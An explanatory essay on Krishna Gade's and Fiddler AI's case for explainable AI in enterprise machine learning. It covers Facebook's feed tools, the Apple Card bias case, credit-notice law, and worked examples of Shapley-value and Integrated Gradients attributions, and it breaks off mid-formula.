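# Krishna Gade's case for explainable AI in enterprise machine learning

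## Krishna Gade, Fiddler and the problem of opaque models

Krishna Gade is a software engineer and the chief executive of Fiddler AI, a company in Palo Alto, California, that sells tools for checking AI systems. He co-founded it in 2018 as Fiddler Labs, after managing engineers on Facebook's News Feed. Over the next three years he argued in interviews, talks and blog posts that businesses needed explainable AI, meaning methods that are supposed to show people why a model made a prediction. He had in mind models that score loan applications, job candidates or posts in a feed. Companies were adopting more and more black-box models of this kind, in which people could not readily follow how the inputs led to a prediction.

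Gade worked on search engines and data systems before turning to explainable AI. He earned a master's degree at the University of Minnesota, where he worked on grouping text documents by topic, and then spent about five and a half years on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. At Twitter he helped rebuild search and later ran a data infrastructure team. At Pinterest he headed data engineering, which included the system for testing every change on a subset of users. He described this history on Datacast, an interview podcast, about four years after founding Fiddler. He also said he took a job at Facebook partly because he was tired of a long commute.

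### The tools at Facebook

Facebook's News Feed ranks the posts available to each user by scores from a set of models. Vanian (2021) reported in *Why investors are backing this former Facebook manager’s ‘explainable A.I.’ startup* that Gade began working on News Feed in 2016. He led a team that built software for the engineers who did the ranking. Quoted in Fiddler AI's company post *The Key Role of Explainable AI in the Next Decade*, Gade recalled that if an executive asked why a certain ad had appeared, the team could not answer, "or at least, not quickly enough."

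The team's first project was a debugger for the feed, which began as an intern's work. Facebook employees complained when their own feeds looked wrong, and engineers then spent hours tracing each complaint. Gade told Datacast that the debugger let an engineer take a story in someone's feed and check whether an out-of-date model was running, an experiment had been set up badly, or bad data was flowing into the system. He said it also showed which features had scored high or low for that story. (A feature is one input to a model, such as how often the user comments on a friend's posts.) Only this last function explained the model; the others looked for faults in the system around it, and a large part of what Fiddler later sold was for faults of that kind.

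Facebook gave every employee a second tool, "Why am I seeing this?", which showed readable reasons for an item in their own feed. Employees who thought the item did not belong there could file a ticket with the feed quality team.

Accounts differ on who the tools were for. Vanian described them as tools for Facebook's developers. Business Insider, which interviewed Gade in 2019, also wrote of internal teams. Martin, in *AI Explains AI*, an article on Nvidia's blog, credited Gade with leading the team behind "Why am I seeing this post?" and said that the feature helped consumers as well as staff. Gade told Datacast that employees got the tool first and the public got it later.

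The dates support the sequence but limit how much credit Gade can receive for the public feature. Sethuraman (2019), a Facebook product manager, announced it in *Why Am I Seeing This?*. KTVU's *Facebook now explains why you saw a post on the News Feed* (2019) places the announcement on a Sunday, which would be 31 March 2019. Gade had left by then. O'Reilly's *Krishna Gade* (2019), a speaker page for a conference held on 25–28 March, already lists him as founder and chief executive of Fiddler, which had existed since the previous October. Sethuraman mentions neither Gade nor an earlier tool for employees. Most likely, his team built the internal version and other people at Facebook finished and released the public one, but how much of the first went into the second is unknown.

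The public tool also showed less than the debugger. Users who opened the menu on a post learned why it was eligible to appear, for instance because it came from a friend or a group they had joined. They also saw which kinds of information generally had the most influence on the order of posts: how often they interacted with particular people, pages and groups, how often they interacted with that type of post, and how popular the post was. Sethuraman's description includes no scores for the individual post.

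Gade told Datacast that this was the industry's first explainability tool at large scale. That is hard to reconcile with Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" feature, which the company had offered users since 2014, two years before he arrived. A narrower claim holds up, at least for Facebook, because Sethuraman wrote that the company had never before built information about ranking directly into the app.

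### The company

Gade said he left because Facebook and Google could afford to build such tools and most companies could not. He founded Fiddler with Amit Paka, a classmate from Minnesota and former colleague at Microsoft who had already started and sold two companies. Martin reported that Paka had worked on shopping apps at Samsung and had seen how little anyone understood the models that picked the recommendations. Baker (2019), in *Next-Generation Explainable AI Engine Fiddler Labs Secures $10.2 Million In Funding*, dates the launch to October 2018.

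Lightspeed Venture Partners and Lux Capital led the September 2019 funding round in Baker's title, which brought Fiddler's total funding to $13 million, according to Business Insider. In June 2021 Fiddler raised another $32 million in a round led by Insight Partners, with Lockheed Martin and Amazon's Alexa Fund among the other investors. By then, as Vanian noted, IBM, Microsoft and Google were all selling similar tools and had more customers.

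Fiddler promoted the idea of explainable AI from its first day, while it was still building the product. Gade told Datacast that the category hardly existed, so he and his staff set out to create it with blog posts and frequent trips to New York to see people in financial services, the company's main target. Much of Fiddler's case for explainable AI was therefore also sales material, and not all of it was Gade's. The Fiddler AI blog's list of posts on the subject credits him with only two between October 2019 and January 2022, and colleagues with most of the others. Researchers on the staff did the more technical work. Ankur Taly presented the company's 2020 explainers on Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, the two methods behind its early explanations, and he and Luke Merrick, a data scientist at Fiddler, published research on the weaknesses of Shapley values.

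In early November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler, where Gade was still chief executive. CrowdStrike did not disclose a price, but *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of $400 million. The sale was still pending in mid-November, when EconoTimes published *AMD Announces Fiddler AI Collaboration to Monitor Agent Activity* (2026).

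### A loan model, readable and opaque

Gade's usual example was lending. Suppose a lender wants to know how likely an applicant is to default. It has records of past loans, including which borrowers repaid. A training program uses these records to produce a model, which is a procedure that takes in facts about a new applicant, called features, and returns the predicted risk as a number. The three features in Fiddler's own illustration are the amount requested, the applicant's income and the applicant's FICO score, a standard American credit rating.

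The simplest useful model gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results. With invented weights it might look like this:

risk points = 50 + (amount ÷ 1,000) − (income ÷ 2,000) − ((credit score − 600) ÷ 10)

An applicant who asks for $20,000, earns $50,000 a year and has a credit score of 650 gets 50 + 20 − 25 − 5, or 40 points. A lender that refuses everyone at 35 points or above would refuse this applicant, and anyone can see why from the arithmetic. The size of the request added 20 points, so a request for $14,000 would have brought the total to 34 and secured the loan. A model like this is interpretable, meaning simple enough for a person to read directly. A short decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction, is also interpretable. Size matters as much as type, since nobody can take in a weighted sum of five thousand features or a tree with ten thousand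 branches.

Now suppose the lender replaces the formula with boosted decision trees, which often predict better. The training program builds a small tree, measures its errors, builds a second tree to correct them, and repeats this for perhaps five hundred rounds. The prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs. Each tree is easy to read. For example, one might add a third of a point when income is below $45,000 and the request is above $15,000. But the model as a whole is a black box, because income now appears in hundreds of trees, in combination with other features, and no single weight describes its effect. Another $10,000 a year may lower the predicted risk a lot for one applicant and not at all for another. Deep neural networks, which pass the inputs through many layers of arithmetic, are black boxes for similar reasons.

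A model can be a black box in this sense even to its owner. The lender owns the five hundred trees and can print them all. Facebook owned its ranking models too, but Gade complained that its engineers could not say what the models were doing. He told Datacast that the feed ran on a simple logistic regression in 2012, a weighted sum much like the formula above with a last step that turns it into a probability, and that large combinations of models had replaced it within four years. People also use "black box" more loosely, to include models that are kept secret. Martin's article opens with a customer whose online loan application has just failed without a reason given. Even the one-line formula would be a black box to that customer if the lender kept it secret. Disclosing the formula would solve that problem, but disclosing the five hundred trees would help hardly anyone.

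A lender with a black-box model can go back to an interpretable one, or keep the model and use a separate method to explain its predictions. Gade's company, Fiddler AI, was built on the second approach, called post-hoc explanation. Fiddler described its method as repeatedly changing the inputs and recording what happens to the result. This produces a score for each feature. For example, the requested loan amount might raise one person's risk by 20%, while income might raise another's by 25%.

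The difficulty shows up as soon as two features work together. Say that the boosted trees also give the applicant above 40 points, and that a tester tries some changes, again with invented numbers:

| Change to the application | Weighted formula | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Income raised from $50,000 to $70,000 | 30 | 38 |
| Request cut from $20,000 to $10,000 | 30 | 37 |
| Both changes | 20 | 25 |

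In the formula, each change is worth 10 points, and the two together are worth 20. In the trees, the changes are worth 2 and 3 points separately but 15 together. The extra 10 points come from combining the changes, and the trees don't determine how to divide them between income and loan size. A method that reports one score per feature therefore needs a rule for dividing them, and Shapley values provide one.

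The formula is the whole computation, so a person who reads it correctly knows how the lender got to 40. A post-hoc explanation comes from a second computation with its own assumptions, and it can be incomplete or wrong even though the model hasn't changed. Neither kind of explanation shows that the model is any good, since even a perfectly readable formula may be bad at predicting who will repay.

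Explanations also differ in how much they cover. The refused applicant wants to know about one prediction, while the lender's risk managers are more likely to want a summary of the whole model, showing which features matter most across, say, ten thousand applications. Credit score may affect the predictions most overall, while the size of the request matters most for this applicant, whose score is middling. Averages can also hide a feature's effect. If a feature raises the risk for half the applicants and lowers it by the same amount for the other half, its average contribution is zero, although it has affected every one of them. Facebook's public feature gave both kinds of explanation, first a reason that applied to the particular post and then a list of what generally counts.

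Gade argues that a company cannot safely deploy or trust a black-box model unless its people can get explanations of the model's predictions, both before release and while the model is in use. He told Business Insider that "pretty much every company in the world" that brings in machine learning will need these explanations, for reasons ranging from regulation to customer trust.

Fiddler's main product in 2026 is the software offered in its *AI Control Plane* to evaluate, monitor and restrict AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a company's systems with little supervision. *The AI Control Plane for Enterprise Agents*, a summary of the company's whole range, lists explainability as one item under traditional models, next to performance monitoring and the detection of drift in a model's data.

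## Gade's reasons why companies need explanations

Gade made several arguments for explainable AI, some much stronger than others. Fiddler's summary of a podcast interview he gave around 2021, *How Explainable AI Keeps Decision-Making Algorithms Understandable, Efficient, and Trustworthy*, lists four. Explanations help engineers find faults in a model, show when its training data is out of date, help catch bias and help satisfy regulators. Fiddler gave a fifth reason in a post about Google, arguing that a company should not be the only one to explain the models it builds.

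### Debugging

When ordinary software fails, a programmer can usually trace the error to a line of code. *AI Needs a New Developer Stack*, an unsigned Fiddler post, complained that machine learning has no equivalent. Models are often opaque, so engineers struggle to pinpoint why a model misclassified a particular example. Gade almost certainly wrote the post, since it mentions a dashboard that "my team built at Pinterest".

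Gade thought it would help if engineers could see how the features relate to the "target variable", the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Explanation methods instead show how the features relate to the model's prediction, which differs from the outcome when the model is wrong.

If a clerk enters the applicant's income in the earlier loan formula as $5,000 instead of $50,000, the total rises from 40 points to 62.5, because income takes off only 2.5 points instead of 25. A score for each feature would identify income as the cause, and an engineer would soon find the typing error. But if the lender's old records listed some repaid loans as defaults, a model trained on them would have the wrong weights, and an accurate explanation of the model would not reveal the error. Somebody would have to check the records to find it. An engineer who learns that five hundred trees give income too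 much influence cannot fix this by correcting a line of code, and still has to change the data or the features and train the model again.

Explanations were only one of the missing tools Gade listed, and several of the others would catch a fault before anyone needed an explanation. He wanted version control for datasets, unit tests that catch bad data, and quick tests that replay old examples through a new model. He also wanted engineers to check performance on subsets of the data, since a model with a better overall score can still do badly on some of them.

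Gade's evidence that explanations speed up the work is mostly customer testimony that he relayed himself. Hired, a job marketplace, used deep neural networks to match candidates with recruiters, and its staff had no clear way to tell why the system had rejected someone. Gade said in the podcast interview that Hired was now using Fiddler to fix defects in its models and to treat candidates of different genders and ethnicities equitably. Fiddler gives no figures for either. He also described a conversation with the head of analytics at a large insurer, where many models never went into use. Staff there did not know which models were good, had no good tools to measure their performance, and could not understand them in any depth, though only the last of these complaints is about explanation.

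### Maintenance

Gade's argument about maintenance is more developed. He set it out in Fiddler's *Explainable Monitoring* in April 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting the data that many companies relied on. (The post is unsigned, but the blog's index, Fiddler's *Explainable AI*, credits it to him.) "Explainable monitoring" is the company's term for tracking a deployed model and using explanations to find the causes of problems. Paka and Aalok Shanbhag, a data scientist at the company, presented the same material at the end of that month in a webinar, Fiddler's *Why Monitoring is Critical to Successful AI Deployments* (2020).

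Gade wrote that most companies discover a model has gone wrong only after the damage is done, sometimes when a business figure such as sales has fallen. He advised them to watch for earlier signs: changes in the model's predictions, errors in the input data, and data drift, a change in the inputs compared with the training data. When one of these signs appears, he recommended using explanations to find the cause, then either retraining the model on new data or repairing the pipeline, the chain of programs that delivers the data.

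Gade's example of drift is a model trained on people aged 20 to 60 that starts to receive data on people aged 60 to 80. Suppose an insurer runs such a model, built from boosted trees. Monitoring software compares this month's ages with those in the training data and raises an alert. This step doesn't require an explanation of the model, since a simple chart of ages would also show the change. But the trees have no branches above age 60, because the training data had no one older, so the model gives a 78-year-old the same prediction as a 60-year-old whose other details match.

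The insurer then looks at feature attributions, which are scores that measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The shift in age may be harmless if age contributes almost nothing, but the alert deserves attention if age contributes a lot. This check is useful when a dozen of a model's two hundred features have drifted at once, and Gade warned that too many alerts create noise.

Finding the cause is harder. The insurer may have started selling to retired people, in which case it should retrain the model, though it may have to wait until it knows what these customers claim. Or an upstream program may have begun to misread dates of birth and add twenty years to everyone's age. Then the insurer should repair the program, and retraining on the faulty data would make things worse. An attribution depends only on the model and its inputs, so a false age of 70 gets the same score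 as a true one. To tell the two causes apart, someone has to check where the data came from.

The pandemic also caused a problem that explanations could not reveal. Gade recalled in the podcast interview that models trained on "prehistoric pre-coronavirus data" suddenly lost accuracy. Some of the change would have appeared in the models' inputs, such as what people bought. But if a borrower looked safe in January and lost her job in April, her application, the model's prediction and the explanation would all have stayed the same, and only her missed payments would have shown the problem. Fiddler treats such cases as model decay and recommends monitoring outcomes "when available", which for loans can be months later.

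### Bias and the Apple Card

On bias, Gade's main example was the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple and Goldman Sachs launched in August 2019. That November the technology executive David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, even though they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar gap. Heinemeier Hansson blamed sex discrimination, and nobody in customer service could tell him how the bank had set the limits.

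In *Explainable AI*, a 2020 article for bankers, Gade offered a "foundational fix" in five steps. A bank should examine its data for bias, check individual predictions, validate every version of the model, track all the models it uses, and monitor their performance and fairness. Only checking individual predictions is explanation in the usual sense; the other steps are testing and record-keeping that a bank could do without explanations. Gade wrote that Goldman might have avoided the dispute "if humans had visibility into every stage of the AI lifecycle". Reviewers could have isolated one input, compared the result with the whole dataset, and overridden decisions they thought unfair. ZingPR, a public relations agency, worked with Gade on the article and placed it in a banking publication.

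The New York State Department of Financial Services then investigated. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a regression analysis of nearly 400,000 applications from New Yorkers, covering the period from the launch to the first complaints. The department looked for disparate treatment, in which a lender deliberately uses a characteristic such as sex, and disparate impact, in which a policy that looks neutral produces unequal results for a protected group. It found no violation of either kind, and concluded that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

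Gade had repeated the complaint that women got lower credit limits than their husbands when all their other inputs were the same. The department found that the spouses who complained typically had different credit scores and histories. In some couples, only one partner was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. When the department asked, Goldman could identify the factors, such as debts, income and missed payments, behind its decision on everyone who had complained to it.

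So the case is poor evidence that explanations would have caught a biased model, because the regulator found no unlawful bias. It also suggests that explanations are the wrong first test. Goldman said that its model did not use gender, and an explanation attributes nothing to a feature the model does not use. Bias can still enter through features correlated with gender, but detecting it requires comparing the results for men and women. Osonde Osoba had recommended this kind of test in RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) and predicted that it would probably have exposed bias, but the regulator's comparison did not expose any.

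The department's finding also has limits. Outsiders cannot check it because the department published neither the variables in its regression nor the numerical results. The department also warned that a lawful credit score can perpetuate past discrimination. For example, a wife may have a thinner credit record because her name was never on the mortgage, and a model that treats equal records equally will still give her less credit.

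The case does support a narrower claim about customers. In the podcast interview, Gade recalled that Goldman's support staff answered complaints with "It's just the algorithm." The bank could give reasons to a regulator, but it had not given them to the people affected, and new cardholders had to wait six months before they could appeal. Software that showed support agents the main factors in a decision might have helped, if the bank had also let agents share them with customers. A trial run with married couples might also have warned Goldman. The department thought the bank had rushed the launch and had not prepared for its model to surprise applicants. If so, Gade was right that more visibility might have prevented the dispute, though Fiddler went further and suggested that the bank could have caught the problem by validating the model before release.

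### Regulation

Gade told Business Insider in 2019 that "there are regulations coming up on AI", so companies would have to build transparency for customers and regulators. The abstract of his TWIMLcon talk, *Why and How to Build Explainability into your ML Workflow* (2019), mentioned hefty fines. Seven years later, the duties that matter most for credit come from laws that existed when he spoke, and the rules written specifically for AI have been slower to arrive.

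In the United States, the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law from the 1970s, requires a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse action notice. The notice must give the main reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must reflect factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a main reason, even if the applicant will not see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

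The commentary does not insist on one method for picking the reasons, but it gives two examples. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Here is that method applied to the earlier formula, in which a total of 35 or more meant refusal. The averages are invented:

| Feature | Refused applicant | Average for those who just passed | Difference |
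|---|---|---|---|
| Amount requested | +20 | +15 | 5 points worse |
| Income | −25 | −23 | 2 points better |
| Credit score | −5 | −8 | 3 points worse |
| Total, with the starting 50 | 40 | 34 | 6 points worse |

The notice would list the amount requested as the first reason and the credit score as the second. The method works for the formula, which assigns points to each feature, but not for the five hundred trees. The CFPB accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of its two examples, but does not explain how to show similarity for a model that has no points. Gade's argument is strongest here, because the law requires a ranking of features and a black-box model does not produce one.

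The CFPB concluded in a 2022 circular that a lender cannot excuse itself because its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault). The circular appeared in the Federal Register on 14 June 2022, the same day as a sponsored post by Gade (2022), *AI regulations are here. Are you ready?* CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, together with a later one on the same notices. Lenders must still give reasons, because that duty is in the regulation. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once because it no longer wanted to issue guidance, and NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that it did not question their conclusions.

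US law on bias has weakened more. Since 21 July 2026 the federal regulation no longer recognises disparate impact, one of the two tests that the New York regulator applied to Goldman. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists the three main changes, none of which concerns adverse action notices. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading of the Act. States can also act on their own. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* cites a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender, based partly on AI models that could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

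European law requires more than a list of factors. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The leading case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* explains that under a 2023 ruling, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. It therefore does not matter that the phone company, rather than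 Dun & Bradstreet, turned her down.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the ruling of 27 February 2025. The company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what changes to the input would have changed the prediction. The loan applicant above, for example, would learn that a request for $14,000 would have succeeded. The applicant could not learn this from a ranked list of features, though such a list can satisfy the American rule.

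Goldman did some of this without a court order. In June 2020 it began inviting some refused Apple Card applicants into a programme that offered approval if they completed set steps, such as paying down debt. The New York State Department of Financial Services later reported that more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved.

The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to the regulation Gade predicted, but its main rules for credit models do not yet apply. The Act classes credit assessment as high-risk. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and postponed the obligations for this group of systems. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to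 an explanation of decisions based on a high-risk system. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* does not include that article in the sections it lists as postponed. But those sections include the test for what counts as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

### Who should do the explaining

Google began selling an explanation service to its cloud customers in late 2019. Fiddler welcomed the service as proof that explainable AI had become mainstream, but argued that customers should not rely on it. Fiddler's unsigned *Explainable AI Goes Mainstream But Who Should Be Explaining?* calls for a "separation between church and state". If Google both builds and explains a model, customers have no independent reason to believe the explanation. Fiddler therefore called third-party explainers "crucial".

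Fiddler also quotes two unnamed senior people at Google who had doubted the whole idea. One expected that researchers might end up training a second system to explain the first. Presumably, the worry is that the second system could learn to give explanations that sound right but have little to do with what the first one computed. The other thought that explanations "can't deliver the protection you're hoping for" and offer only "incomplete inspiration". In other words, they might suggest what to investigate but should not reassure anyone that a model is safe.

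Fiddler presented the new service as a change of mind at Google, though it also guessed that Google had responded to customers or spotted a growing market. A company can sell a product that some of its own staff doubt. Both objections apply regardless of who runs the software. An attribution method that leaves something out does so whether Fiddler or Google runs it.

The argument also suited Fiddler, which now had a very large competitor that sold both models and explanations. Fiddler was itself only partly independent, because its customers were the businesses whose models it explained. A bank could run the software itself and choose which results to show. In the Apple Card case, the outside check came from a regulator that could demand the bank's data.

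In the Dun & Bradstreet case, an expert appointed by the Austrian court made a more demanding proposal. The customer would receive the formula, her own values and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the explanation herself. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company claiming such material is a trade secret or contains other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

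## How Fiddler's explanations were calculated

Fiddler's early explanations used two methods, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Both compare the model's prediction for one input with its prediction for another, or with its average prediction over many inputs, and divide the difference among the features. The explanation therefore depends on the comparison as well as on the model. In 2019, two Fiddler employees showed how much changing the comparison can alter an explanation.

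### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. In a March 2020 Fiddler video, Ankur Taly compared it to handing out bonuses. If we know what profit a company would make with any subset of its employees, we can add the employees one at a time and credit each with the resulting change in profit. An employee's Shapley value is their average credit across every possible order of arrival.

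The usual formula groups together all the orders in which the same colleagues arrive first. For player i among n players, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. |S| is the size of the group and v(S) is the payoff it earns without anyone else, so the last bracket is what i adds by joining. The first bracket is the fraction of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

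Only this rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total payoff.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Symmetry: two players who always add the same amount get equal shares.
- Linearity: if the profit comes from two departments, each player's share is the sum of the shares from each department.

To explain a prediction, the method treats the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. Unlike a company that loses an employee, a loan model cannot run without a value for income, so the usual solution is to replace an absent feature with its value from a reference input.

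The boosted trees in the earlier loan example gave the applicant 40 points. They gave 25 to someone who earned $70,000 instead of $50,000 and asked for $10,000 instead of $20,000. If that second person is the reference input, there are 15 points to divide. Changing the income to the applicant's first raises the score from 25 to 37, and then changing the request raises it to 40, so income gets 12 points and the request gets 3. In the other order, the request gets 13 and income gets 2. Averaging the two orders gives income 7 points and the request 8. The two changes add 10 fewer points together than they would separately, and averaging subtracts half of that difference from each feature's share.

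Two features require four predictions, one for each combination of present and absent features, and every further feature doubles the number. In *Explaining AI*, a 2019 talk for Fiddler, Merrick used a loan model with 134 inputs, for which an exact calculation would take about 2 × 10⁴⁰ predictions. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes that a method meant to work on any model cannot avoid this exponential growth, although shortcuts exist for particular kinds of model. One such shortcut, TreeSHAP, works on decision trees.

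For other models, software estimates the values from a sample. One method draws some orders at random and averages over them, which requires roughly one prediction per feature for each order. Another method, KernelSHAP, samples combinations of features and fits a weighted regression whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values. Fiddler said in an undated post, which Taly co-wrote, that it knew of no systematic study of how good such approximations are.

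### The good lifter

The axioms do not specify where the values of absent features should come from. Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave two answers in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They defined their attributions, called SHAP, by averaging over records that match the person on the features that are present. For KernelSHAP, they allowed a simplification that treats the features as independent, so the software can draw the absent values from all the records.

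The two can disagree badly even without any sampling error, as Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, showed with an invented moving company. Its model recommends every man and no woman, and ignores whether applicants are good at lifting. The applicants are as follows:

| Applicants | Share of all applicants | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Women who lift poorly | 10% | 0 |
| Women who lift well | 0% | 0 |
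| Men who lift poorly | 40% | 1 |
| Men who lift well | 50% | 1 |

The average score is 0.9. A man who lifts well scores 1, so there is 0.1 to explain.

Under the SHAP definition, knowing only that he is a man raises the expected score from 0.9 to 1. Knowing only that he lifts well also raises it to 1, because every good lifter in the data is a man. So the fact considered first gets the whole 0.1, and the other gets nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives sex and lifting ability 0.05 each.

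KernelSHAP keeps his lifting ability and draws his sex from all applicants, 90% of whom are men. The average score stays at 0.9, so lifting ability adds nothing whether it is added before or after sex. The method therefore attributes 0.10 to sex and 0.00 to lifting ability.

SHAP correctly calculates how much each fact reveals about the likely score, and lifting ability does reveal the applicant's sex. But the result would mislead anyone checking the model for discrimination, because a model that uses only sex would appear to give equal weight to lifting ability. KernelSHAP avoids this problem by scoring hypothetical women who lift well, though the data contain none.

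Merrick and Taly also tried a second model, which recommends only men who lift well, and two older methods. QII draws each absent feature separately from the values that occur in the data, and IME gives every possible value the same chance. The table shows the attributions for the same man, with sex first and lifting ability second:

| Method | Model that hires all men | Model that hires men who lift well |
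|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.028 and 0.472 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.10 and 0.00 | 0.050 and 0.450 |
| QII | 0.10 and 0.00 | 0.075 and 0.475 |
| IME | 0.50 and 0.00 | 0.375 and 0.375 |

The second model requires both qualities equally, yet KernelSHAP gives lifting ability nine times as much credit as sex. This is because most applicants are men, so being a man does little to set this applicant apart from the average.

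IME looks best here, but it did badly on real data. Merrick and Taly used it to explain why a model predicted that a well-educated person was unlikely to earn more than $50,000 a year. IME gave nearly all the attribution to capital gains, which were zero for this person and for over 90% of the people in the data. IME draws values evenly from the whole range, so it almost never draws exactly zero. It was therefore comparing this person with people who had capital gains, who are rare in the data.

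Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) independently reached a similar conclusion at Google in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. They trained a diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten features, but the SHAP definition, applied to the training data, still gave those seven some of the credit for its predictions.

### Choosing the comparison

Merrick and Taly's remedy, which they called "formulate, approximate, explain", was to make the user choose the comparison. First the user formulates a question that picks out a group of reference inputs. For instance, to explain why a program graded an essay B+, one might compare it with the essays that got A− rather than with every essay. The software then draws references from this group and approximates the Shapley values against each one separately. The last step is to summarise the results with a margin of error.

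This works because of the linearity axiom. The Shapley values computed against a group of references are the average of the values computed against each member, so a KernelSHAP attribution is an average of many one-to-one comparisons. The spread of those comparisons gives a 95% confidence interval by the standard formula, the mean plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of references. The SHAP definition that gave misleading attributions in the hiring example cannot be broken down this way.

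Merrick and Taly tried the procedure on a model built from boosted trees and five features of Lending Club loans. They assumed that the lender would accept only the safest 15% of applications (the paper's appendix has 20%), and picked a rejected applicant with a predicted default risk of 0.28. They then explained this figure against all applicants and against the accepted ones:

| | Against all applicants | Against accepted applicants |
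|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Address | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | +0.02 |

Most of the people in the first comparison had also been rejected. The applicant's credit score was probably not unusual among them, but it mattered in the second comparison, with people who got loans. Merrick and Taly concluded that the ordinary explanation would have misled people into thinking the last three features were unimportant. Their conclusion is fair, but the change is modest, since the two largest reasons stay the same and in the same order. Oddly, income counts against the applicant in the second comparison, although Merrick and Taly picked this case because the borrower's income was high.

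For a refused applicant, the accepted group is clearly the better comparison. It is close to the method in the CFPB's commentary, which compares the applicant with people who barely passed. But a lender that can choose the reference can influence the reasons, because a feature gets no attribution if the reference and the applicant have the same value for it. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this as useful, since a reference of the applicant's age limits the explanation to things the applicant can change. The same choice would hide the effect of age from someone checking the model for age discrimination, so an attribution means little unless the reader knows the reference.

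The paper's other warnings come from a model of hourly bike rentals, also with five features. It predicted 210 rentals for 9 pm on a day in May 2012, compared with an average of 151. The attribution for the hour of day, calculated from 100 randomly drawn reference hours, was −10, with a 95% interval from −36 to 15. Because that interval includes zero, it was unclear whether the late hour had raised or lowered the prediction. Merrick and Taly noted that the official KernelSHAP software displays a warning when users supply more than 100 references, and that existing methods gave no intervals.

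With the full test data, the interval shrank to between 0.0 and 5.1, so a user would wrongly conclude, with some confidence, that the hour hardly mattered. In more than 60% of the single comparisons, the hour of day had the largest effect of any feature. Merrick and Taly sorted the comparisons into five clusters with similar attributions. The 9 pm hour added 140 rentals when compared with a cluster of mostly quiet hours, where the average prediction was 28, and subtracted 247 when compared with a cluster of busy hours, where the average was 375. These effects nearly cancelled out in the overall mean, which was 3.

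More data fixed the first problem but made the second harder to notice. Merrick and Taly therefore advised checking the spread of the attributions before relying on a mean, and suggested clusters as a better summary. They admitted choosing the number of clusters arbitrarily. They also reported no test of whether these explanations help people understand a model better, and they based their case for comparisons on earlier psychological research about how people explain surprising events.

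### Integrated Gradients

Taly had helped to invent Fiddler's other method, Integrated Gradients, while he was at Google. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) designed it for neural networks, which may have thousands of inputs. A gradient measures how fast the prediction changes as each feature changes slightly. The gradient at the input itself can be misleading. Suppose predicted risk falls as income rises to $100,000 and then levels off. For an applicant who earns $150,000, the gradient for income is zero, even though the high income is the reason for the low risk.

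Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting at a reference input x′ and moving in a straight line to the actual input x, adding up the gradients on the way. For a model F, the attribution to feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

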